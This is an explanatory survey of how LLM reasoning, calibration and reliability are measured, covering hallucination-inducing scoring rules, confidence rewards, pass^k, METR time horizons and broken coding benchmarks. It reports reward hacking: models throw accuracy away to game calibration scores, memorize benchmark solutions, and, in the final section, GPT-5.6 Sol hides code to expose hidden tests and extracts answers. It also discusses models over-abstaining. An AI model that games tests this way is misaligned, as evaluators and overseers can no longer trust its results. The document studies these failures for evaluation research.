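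The way the problem is written also matters. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication looks hard for transformers because they receive the digits in a single line, which separates digits that need to interact. When the digit products are arranged in a grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough.

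GPT-4's score is now out of date. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 recent models. Most got over 90% of three-digit products right without any written reasoning, but even the leading models couldn't do five-digit products unless they could write out their reasoning. The limit has risen, but it still depends on the amount of calculation. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) predicts accuracy from the total number of digits multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. That gives 16 for 4,000 × 3,000 and 64 for 4,827 × 3,916, even though the numbers are equally long.

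Writing out the steps helps models multiply longer numbers, but it doesn't guarantee that they have learned the general method. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had seven older models multiply numbers step by step. The larger models stayed above 50% accuracy on numbers of up to eight digits, but all seven failed at 15 digits. The test was lenient, because an answer within 0.5% of the true product counted as correct even if most of its digits were wrong.

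A model can also reach the right product through incorrect steps. Dziri and colleagues examined correct answers to problems multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit one, a size missing from the training data, and found at least one error in the steps of 82.3% of them. They suspect the model had memorized some products from pretraining. They also found that correct answers tended to involve partial calculations that were common in the training data, which they interpret as pattern matching. This evidence is weaker because common calculations may also be easier.

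### Puzzles that were too long or had no solution

Puzzles can also be made bigger without changing their rules. In River Crossing, one of the puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people in the smaller puzzles and three in the larger ones.

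The models solved none of the puzzles with more than five pairs, but *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that those puzzles have no solution. The puzzle can be solved with at most three pairs if the boat holds two people, and at most five if it holds three. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) found the same limits in its own analysis. The best response to the larger puzzles would have been to say they were impossible, but a test that counts only completed crossings would have marked that wrong.

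*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raised a different objection, that some answers were too long for the models to write. Moving a tower of $N$ discs in the Tower of Hanoi takes $2^N-1$ moves. At about ten tokens per move, the comment's corrected figure, ten discs need about 10,000 tokens and 15 discs need about 328,000. A model could have learned the rule and still run out of tokens. Asking for a short program that prints the moves would test whether it had learned the rule without requiring so much text.

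These objections don't apply to failures on small, solvable puzzles with short answers. The puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two takes only 11 crossings. Even with five pairs, there are only 2,048 ways to place the people and the boat, including the forbidden ones, so an ordinary search program can check them all almost instantly.

Later tests can avoid the original design's mistakes. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated River Crossing using only solvable puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), a single unsafe crossing makes the whole solution invalid, so a model can't pass by breaking the rules to reach the far bank.

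School word problems allow a similar check. A tester can change the names and numbers or add an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the van in a question about how many loaves a baker delivers. A model that has learned the method should do equally well on both versions, provided the new numbers don't make the arithmetic harder. If it does worse on the altered version, it may have memorized the original or learned to rely on something that usually accompanies the right answer.

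### Whether writing the steps solves the problem

A chain of thought can remove the obstacle in the two-step fact experiments. Once a model writes "Michelle", the name becomes part of its input, and the lower layers can retrieve her birth year as they would for a one-step question. Writing the intermediate result has the same effect as running the layers again, so the model no longer needs a second copy of the fact. It still needs to choose the right steps and keep applying them correctly when a problem is unfamiliar. GPT-3 failed on larger multiplications even after training on worked solutions, which shows that this can be difficult too.

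*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tested this by training language models from scratch in an artificial setting with fully controlled data, then changing the task, the length of the reasoning or the format of the question. The paper concludes that a chain of thought imitates patterns from the training data and becomes a "brittle mirage" outside them. But a model trained on one narrow kind of text has learned little that it can use when anything changes. Large commercial models train on far more varied text, so the same change may be much more familiar to them.

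In experiments by Ran-Milo and colleagues on systems of equations, however, the model solved most problems that needed more levels of reasoning than those it had trained on. They also proved that, for a simplified transformer, training time grows only polynomially with the length of the chain if a fixed share of the training examples are easy. The proof also requires some hard examples, but the experiments succeeded with examples of intermediate difficulty. Their model had ordinary pretraining and then learned from rewards for correct answers, and either could explain why it did better on longer problems than the models in the mirage experiments.

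Some apparent limits may come from the way a model writes out its work. Patil and colleagues asked their seven models to add up many small products, such as 3×2 + 6×5 + 4×8. All seven were always correct with up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30. The paper calls this a hard architectural constraint, because the models must hold many results at once. But a model that wrote down a running total after each product would need to keep track of only one number. The test included no models trained to reason at length, so it can't show that the architecture caused the collapse.

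The same study includes an example of a sound shortcut. When the task was to add the same number up to 300 times, Claude 3.5 Haiku multiplied instead and was always right, while most of the other models lost count. Multiplication is much less work than repeated addition, but unlike counting the rules in a logic puzzle, it gives the right answer in every case.

### From mathematics to other subjects

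If training in mathematics teaches a general way of reasoning, it should also help in other subjects. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) took more than 20 open-weight models that were strong in mathematics and tested them on other tasks. These included reasoning tasks, such as science questions, programming and planning, and tasks that require much less reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. Only some of the models carried their gains over to other subjects, so a high mathematics score is weak evidence of better reasoning in general. In Yang's study, mathematics-trained models improved by a few points in physics, which also suggests that transfer exists but can be small.

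The training method could partly explain the difference. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches the style and layout of someone else's solutions, so it can change a model's behavior a lot. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own text, so it should disturb unrelated abilities less, although a reward can still spread a shortcut that works only in mathematics.

To test this fairly, researchers need to train two copies of the same model on the same problems, one by each method, then compare them on subjects neither has practised. Zhai and colleagues came close with their search agents. The copy trained by reinforcement learning solved more new questions than the copy trained to imitate expert solutions. But both copies had trained on questions of that kind, so the result shows better generalization within one task, not transfer to another subject.

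## Scoring rules that reward guessing

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. An outcome reward that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such scoring helps explain why language models *hallucinate*, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

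One explanation for models' false statements is that pretraining makes certain errors statistically likely, and that the tests developers use afterwards give higher scores to models that guess.

### Facts that appear only once

Pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. Kalai and colleagues prove this by linking the task of generating statements to the task of classifying them. In the classification task, half the statements come from the (true) training text and half are plausible errors picked at random, and the job is to tell which are valid. Any language model can act as the classifier if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of plausible errors and $V$ the set of valid statements. The two error rates then satisfy

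$$\text{err}_{\text{generate}}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{classify}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, because a model with a large gap could fit the text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

If the model has never seen a person's birthday, no pattern distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the classifier is wrong about half the time. The formula then implies that nearly all the dates the model generates for such people are false. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would match the training text very poorly.

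The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how often a model will encounter a fact it has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom make mistakes about capital cities, which appear many times in the data.

The exact bound is weaker than the simplified version. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, subtracts a term of $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt N$ for $N$ training examples. With $\delta=0$, this lowers a guaranteed error rate of 20% to about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million.

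An earlier form of this result appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The title can mislead because "calibrated" refers to the probabilities the model gives to pieces of text, not to any confidence it states. A model that learns to say "I don't know" where its training text gave a date becomes less calibrated in that sense, though its stated confidence may become more accurate. The theorem therefore applies to pretrained models and doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable in a finished product.

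### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. Under ordinary marking, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing earns an average of $0.1\times1-0.9\times3=-2.6$ points, so the model scores higher by abstaining.

In general, an answer with probability $p$ of being right and a penalty of $L$ for being wrong is worth $p-(1-p)L$. That is positive when $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is more than $t$ likely to be right should therefore set the penalty at

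$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

| Confidence needed to answer | Penalty for a wrong answer | Value of a 10% guess | Value of an answer 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.6 | +0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

Giving $t$ points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. If "I don't know" earns 75% credit, guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%.

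GRPO uses these values to update the model. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, two say "I don't know", one guesses right and five guess wrong. Under ordinary marking, the advantages sum to +0.76 for guessing and −0.76 for abstaining. With a three-point penalty for wrong answers, they sum to −2.14 for guessing and +2.14 for abstaining. If all the guesses are wrong, ordinary marking gives every rollout the same score and produces no update, so the model never learns from it to abstain on questions it always gets wrong.

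A benchmark score doesn't change a model's weights, but Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring rules still shape models because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and models. This argument about incentives is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues didn't test it by training models under different scoring rules.

### Rewarding an accurate probability

A fixed penalty for wrong answers gives the model one confidence threshold for every situation. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that the TruthRL method uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to 50% confidence, and that Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. Someone checking the dose of a medicine needs a higher threshold than someone trying to remember the name of a film. If the model states a probability, each of them can decide whether it is high enough.

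Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is known as the Brier score, after a meteorologist's 1950 paper on judging forecasts. If the answer has a true probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

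$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=2pq-q^2=p^2-(p-q)^2$$

The last form provably has both properties the researchers want. For any given answer, the average reward is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With a 60% chance of being right, a model earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% confidence and 0.20 by stating 100%. The self-assessment reward for DeepSeek's prover used the plain difference instead of its square, so a model could earn more reward by overstating its confidence.

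Some similar reward formulas encourage deliberate mistakes, because a model can always be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. The table compares this trick with a sincere attempt that has a 30% chance of being right.

| Expected reward | Best guess, "30% sure" | Best guess, "100% sure" | Deliberately wrong, "0% sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
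| Squared error only | −0.21 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 0.09 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.31 | Minus infinity | 0 |

The logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, has penalties with no upper limit, which can outweigh the point for a right answer. Damani and colleagues show that their result extends to other well-behaved scores with bounded penalties.

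Models do learn to exploit these scoring rules. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), training on the squared error alone reduced one model's accuracy from 31.2% to 0.6%, with almost perfect calibration. Training on the logarithmic score alone reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Rewards that combined correctness with a version of either score produced accuracies between 63% and 72%, while rewarding correctness alone produced only 44%. The gap between the combined rewards and correctness alone is far bigger than the one Damani and colleagues found, so it probably isn't typical.

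### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B model. Their main training set was 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often had incomplete evidence. They tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering general knowledge, science, common sense and mathematics.

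The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by stated confidence. An error of zero means perfect calibration.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
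| Correctness reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37 on HotpotQA, where 37% of its answers were wrong, and 0.46 on the other tests, where 46% were wrong. Reporting 100% confidence in every answer would produce the same calibration errors. The model's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA only because more of the answers were right. On unfamiliar questions, where accuracy hardly changed, it made calibration worse.

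The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. In a second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for the correctness reward, and the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On other subjects, the calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower. Fine-tuning the model on examples of reasoning about uncertainty before reinforcement learning reduced the error on other subjects further, to 0.18, but accuracy dropped to 43.8%. An error of around 0.2 is still large, like that of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain when the chance is 60%.

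### Whether stated confidence reflects internal uncertainty

A model could learn to state suitable confidence levels that have little to do with how uncertain its computations are. Damani and colleagues found that stated confidence can miss information present in a model's token probabilities. In the model trained only for correctness, the probabilities of the answer's tokens were higher for a right HotpotQA answer than for a wrong one 72% of the time. For stated confidence, the figure was 50%, no better than chance. The network's output therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but its stated confidence didn't reflect it. After training with the calibration reward, the figure for stated confidence was 69%.

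The calibration reward seems to account for most of the improvement in calibration. Asking the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating a confidence only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the reward had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

The researchers also checked whether the model's confidences were consistent. When the model analysed the same answer several times, it usually gave similar confidences. Its confidences in different answers to the same question should add up to no more than 100%, since only one can be right. The totals were close to this limit on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar material, where a model might be 70% sure of one answer and 60% sure of another.

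These tests show that a stated probability can predict whether an answer is correct, which is what a user needs from it, but they can't establish that the probability reports some internal state.

### False claims in released models

AI models were severely overconfident in 2025. In the middle of that year, every reported score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, was below 30%, and most models had calibration errors above 70%.

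Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how much abstention rates can vary. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports their results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a statement that only right answers earn credit.

| Model | Scoring rule stated | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
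| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the statement, o4-mini has the higher accuracy even though it is wrong nearly four times as often. With the statement that errors carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini answers almost everything and overtakes o4-mini. Comparing GPT-5-mini's two rows suggests that only about 9% of the answers it had withheld were right. That rate is close to the 10% for the guess in the example above, and withholding such answers makes sense if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a tenth of a point.

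For 2026, the best independent evidence comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The latest results are in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the company launched in October 2026. The shares of wrong answers below, and Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy, are calculated from the published figures.

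| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Early 2026 | 56% | 40% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Early 2026 | 55% | 22% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 54 |

The October version left out questions that had become too easy, so the first three rows aren't strictly comparable with the last two. Within each version, though, models that answer about the same number of questions correctly can differ greatly in how often they are wrong. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy as its predecessor but gave little more than half as many wrong answers. It ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy that spring but only third on net score. Claude Fable 5.1 now gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon,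 but also about five times as many wrong ones.

These comparisons show that a capable model doesn't have to guess, but they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in size, data and other training. Damani and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about the cause, although it used a much smaller model.

### Whether benchmarks will change

Better scoring rules have existed for decades, but they will make little difference if developers keep competing on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than a helpful answer containing false claims.

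They also tested how this affects a developer who wants fewer false claims. In their simple remedy, the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. In February 2026 they tried it on SimpleQA with four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It reduced errors for all four, but also reduced accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its net score rose from 5 to 28. A company that advertises accuracy would have to report a lower figure to offer a more reliable product.

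Kalai and colleagues therefore want existing benchmarks to state the scoring rule in each question, which they call an *open rubric*. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, so the same model can do well under both rules. With open rubrics, the remedy improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried. The improvement at zero penalty is less impressive than it sounds, because there they changed the remedy to choose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

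Stating the rule also didn't make the models cautious enough. Without the remedy, all four had negative scores when a wrong answer lost three or nine points, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. People who use these models seldom say how serious a mistake would be, so a model also has to estimate that.

At least one ranking that developers care about now penalizes wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the weight in its main index and avoiding hallucination another 5%. It measures hallucination as the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering partially. Although accuracy has twice the weight, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results can expect to raise its combined score with one more doubtful answer only if that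 answer is at least about 58% likely to be right. But the index also includes tests with ordinary marking, where any guess can help.

### Too much caution

A model can also avoid false claims by refusing to answer. In an earlier round of the same test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with limited knowledge. In October the lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon wasn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly. On most of the others, it gave no answer or a partial one. *CalibraRL* (2026) points out that excessive abstention withholds answers the model could have got right.

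Training can push a model into abstaining on everything before it has learned enough to do better. If a starting model is right 10% of the time and loses three points for each wrong answer, it scores higher by abstaining on every question. Once every rollout in a group is "I don't know", GRPO makes no update and the model stops learning to solve the problems. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse. According to its full title, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can fail as well.

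A smaller penalty reduces the danger. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. *CalibraRL* adjusts the reward for each question according to how often the model's other attempts at it are right, so abstaining can earn a higher reward on a question that every attempt gets wrong than on one that most attempts get right. This depends on having an answer key during training and on the model learning to tell such questions apart without one.

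## Measuring reliability: repeated trials, task length and defective tests

Most benchmarks report average accuracy, but two models with the same average can differ greatly in reliability. For example, an erratic model might solve each problem in 70% of attempts, while a steady model might always solve the same 70% of problems and never the others.

| Chance of success on a random problem | Erratic model | Steady model |
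|---|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| At least one of eight attempts (pass@8) | above 0.99 | 0.70 |
| All eight attempts | 0.06 | 0.70 |

The erratic model is the better choice if a program can check eight answers and pick a correct one. If nobody checks the answers, the steady model is safer, because its user can learn which problems it solves and give it only those.

### Succeeding every time

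Pass^k is the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the customer-service benchmark τ-bench introduced the measure in 2024. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the benchmark's retail tasks, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25% of the tasks.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, applied a stricter version to current models. Their benchmark contains 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. A language model plays the customer and reveals some facts only if the agent asks. Afterwards a program checks the company's database, and the attempt fails if a required change is missing or the agent has altered anything it shouldn't have. Each model attempted every task 20 times, each time with a fresh copy of the database. The last column is calculated from the other two.

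| Model | Average success | Tasks solved all 20 times | Average success on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 21% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are one point apart on average success, but Astra is much closer to the steady model and Kimi-K3 to the erratic one. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but could seldom be relied on to solve them. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customer, whose replies can differ between attempts.

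Even 20 successes in a row are limited evidence that a model can do a task reliably. A model that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Many benchmarks use only three attempts, and a model that fails 63% of the time has the same chance of passing all three. Three attempts can still reveal large differences across a whole benchmark. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, agents solved a third to a half as many tasks in all three attempts as they solved at least once.

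### Changing the wording and the tools

Repeating the same task doesn't show whether a model can handle small changes to it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. They ran each task five times as written, then with five rewordings of the instructions, with tool failures injected at a rate of 20%, and with changes to the tools' names and data formats. They scored robustness as accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1.

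Most models handled tool failures and format changes well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability. The researchers measured consistency as the average of $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is a model's success rate on a task. The score is 1 for a task the model always or never solves and 0 for one it solves half the time. A model that fails every task therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so the score means little without accuracy.

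The good results for tool failures may be partly due to averaging. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced errors or delays into up to 60% of tool calls. At the highest rate, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once in three attempts fell only from 81% to 77%, but the share it solved all three times fell from 71% to 56.5%. The largest drop in the share solved all three times, among the models tested, was 24 percentage points.

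*ToolRobustBench* (2026), which has 15,456 altered tool-calling cases, found that performance dropped sharply even in models that did well on the unaltered versions. Altering what the tools returned caused the largest drops. One likely reason is that an agent can retry after an error message but has no reason to retry after a wrong result that looks normal.

### How errors accumulate

Inconsistency does more harm on long tasks. If a task has $n$ steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of completing the task is $p^n$. With $p=0.95$, a model completes 36% of 20-step tasks and 0.6% of 100-step tasks.

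This is too pessimistic if the model corrects its own mistakes. A model that corrects 80% of them leaves a lasting error in only 1% of steps, so it completes 82% of 20-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks.

The formula also fails if errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a model gets every step right on half its tasks but only 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 95%, yet it completes 56% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the corresponding result for repeated attempts. If the attempts share some hidden condition $\xi$, such as an ambiguous instruction, and succeed with probability $p(\xi)$ under that condition, then

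$$\text{pass}^k=\mathbb{E}\big[p(\xi)^k\big]\ \ge\ \big(\mathbb{E}[p(\xi)]\big)^k$$

A large gap between the two sides means the attempts aren't independent draws with one common success rate. For GPT-6 Astra's 20 attempts, where the tasks differ in difficulty, the left side is 46.9% and the right side is 0.002%.

### Measuring the length of task a model can do

METR's time horizons show how success changes with the length of a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works, which is usually much less.

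METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures task length. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. It thinks the lengths are probably too high, because the people timed know less about the task than an employee who does similar work every day. Leaving out failed attempts could make the lengths of hard tasks too low, if the people who would have taken longest gave up.

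The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds that the curve uses the logarithm of task length. It can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve reaches 80%, which is $h\times4^{-1/\beta}$. When success falls only gradually with length, the two horizons are far apart.

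### Testing for a constant failure rate

If a model had the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of human working time, its success rate would be $2^{-t/h}$, where $t$ is the task's length in human working time and $h$ is the model's 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon would then be $\log_2 1.25$, or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. This ratio is a baseline for the measured gap between the two horizons.

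METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR estimated the 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The table compares the prediction with a logistic curve through METR's two estimates.

| Task length for a person | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
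| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 6% | 30% |

Claude Opus 4.5 therefore did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and its fitted curve is well above the prediction on very long ones. Both horizons come from this curve, so METR did not get the 27-minute figure by directly counting successes on 27-minute tasks. METR has since changed its task suite and corrected a mistake in the fitting. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new suite, most of the results fell within the earlier margins of error.

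Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, so the mismatch doesn't show that a model becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. In METR's results, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A few impossible tasks would be enough to produce the gap. Suppose a model can never pass 16% of the tasks, and on the other 84% its failure rate is constant per minute of task length. If its 50% horizon is 289 minutes, its 80% horizon is 27 minutes, the same as METR's estimate. The impossible tasks could be beyond the model's ability, or their tests could be faulty. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because it would be sensitive to broken tasks. Measuring it would also require many more tasks, most of them very short.

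METR has few tasks long enough to measure the newest models. The latest model on its page in August 2026 was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, but that only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Tests that reject correct work

Two audits by OpenAI show how common faulty tests can be. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and a program runs hidden tests on its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

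They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are therefore flawed, or 16%, the same as the share of impossible tasks in the example above. OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 solved reliably, where overly lenient tests would be more likely to go unnoticed.

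Models can sometimes pass an unfair test by reproducing a memorized answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its chain of thought mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and the project had added in a later version. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory.

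OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in February 2026, then withdrew the recommendation that July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents investigating the tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken ones, and human engineers found 249. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks.

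Some of those passes may be undeserved. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common judgment was that the tests let incomplete solutions through, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

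Faulty tests distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy. If a test rejects every correct solution, a capable model fails every trial, so it looks perfectly consistent and overconfident. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The models' calibration was noticeably better on those 26 tasks than on the full set, but their consistency was not reliably better.

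A language model judge can introduce other errors. In Claw-Eval, a judge that had the full transcript and the grading program's code still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that fixed rules had detected by checking the agent's actions.

### Three scores for one model

A model may also pass a sound test by cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

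| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

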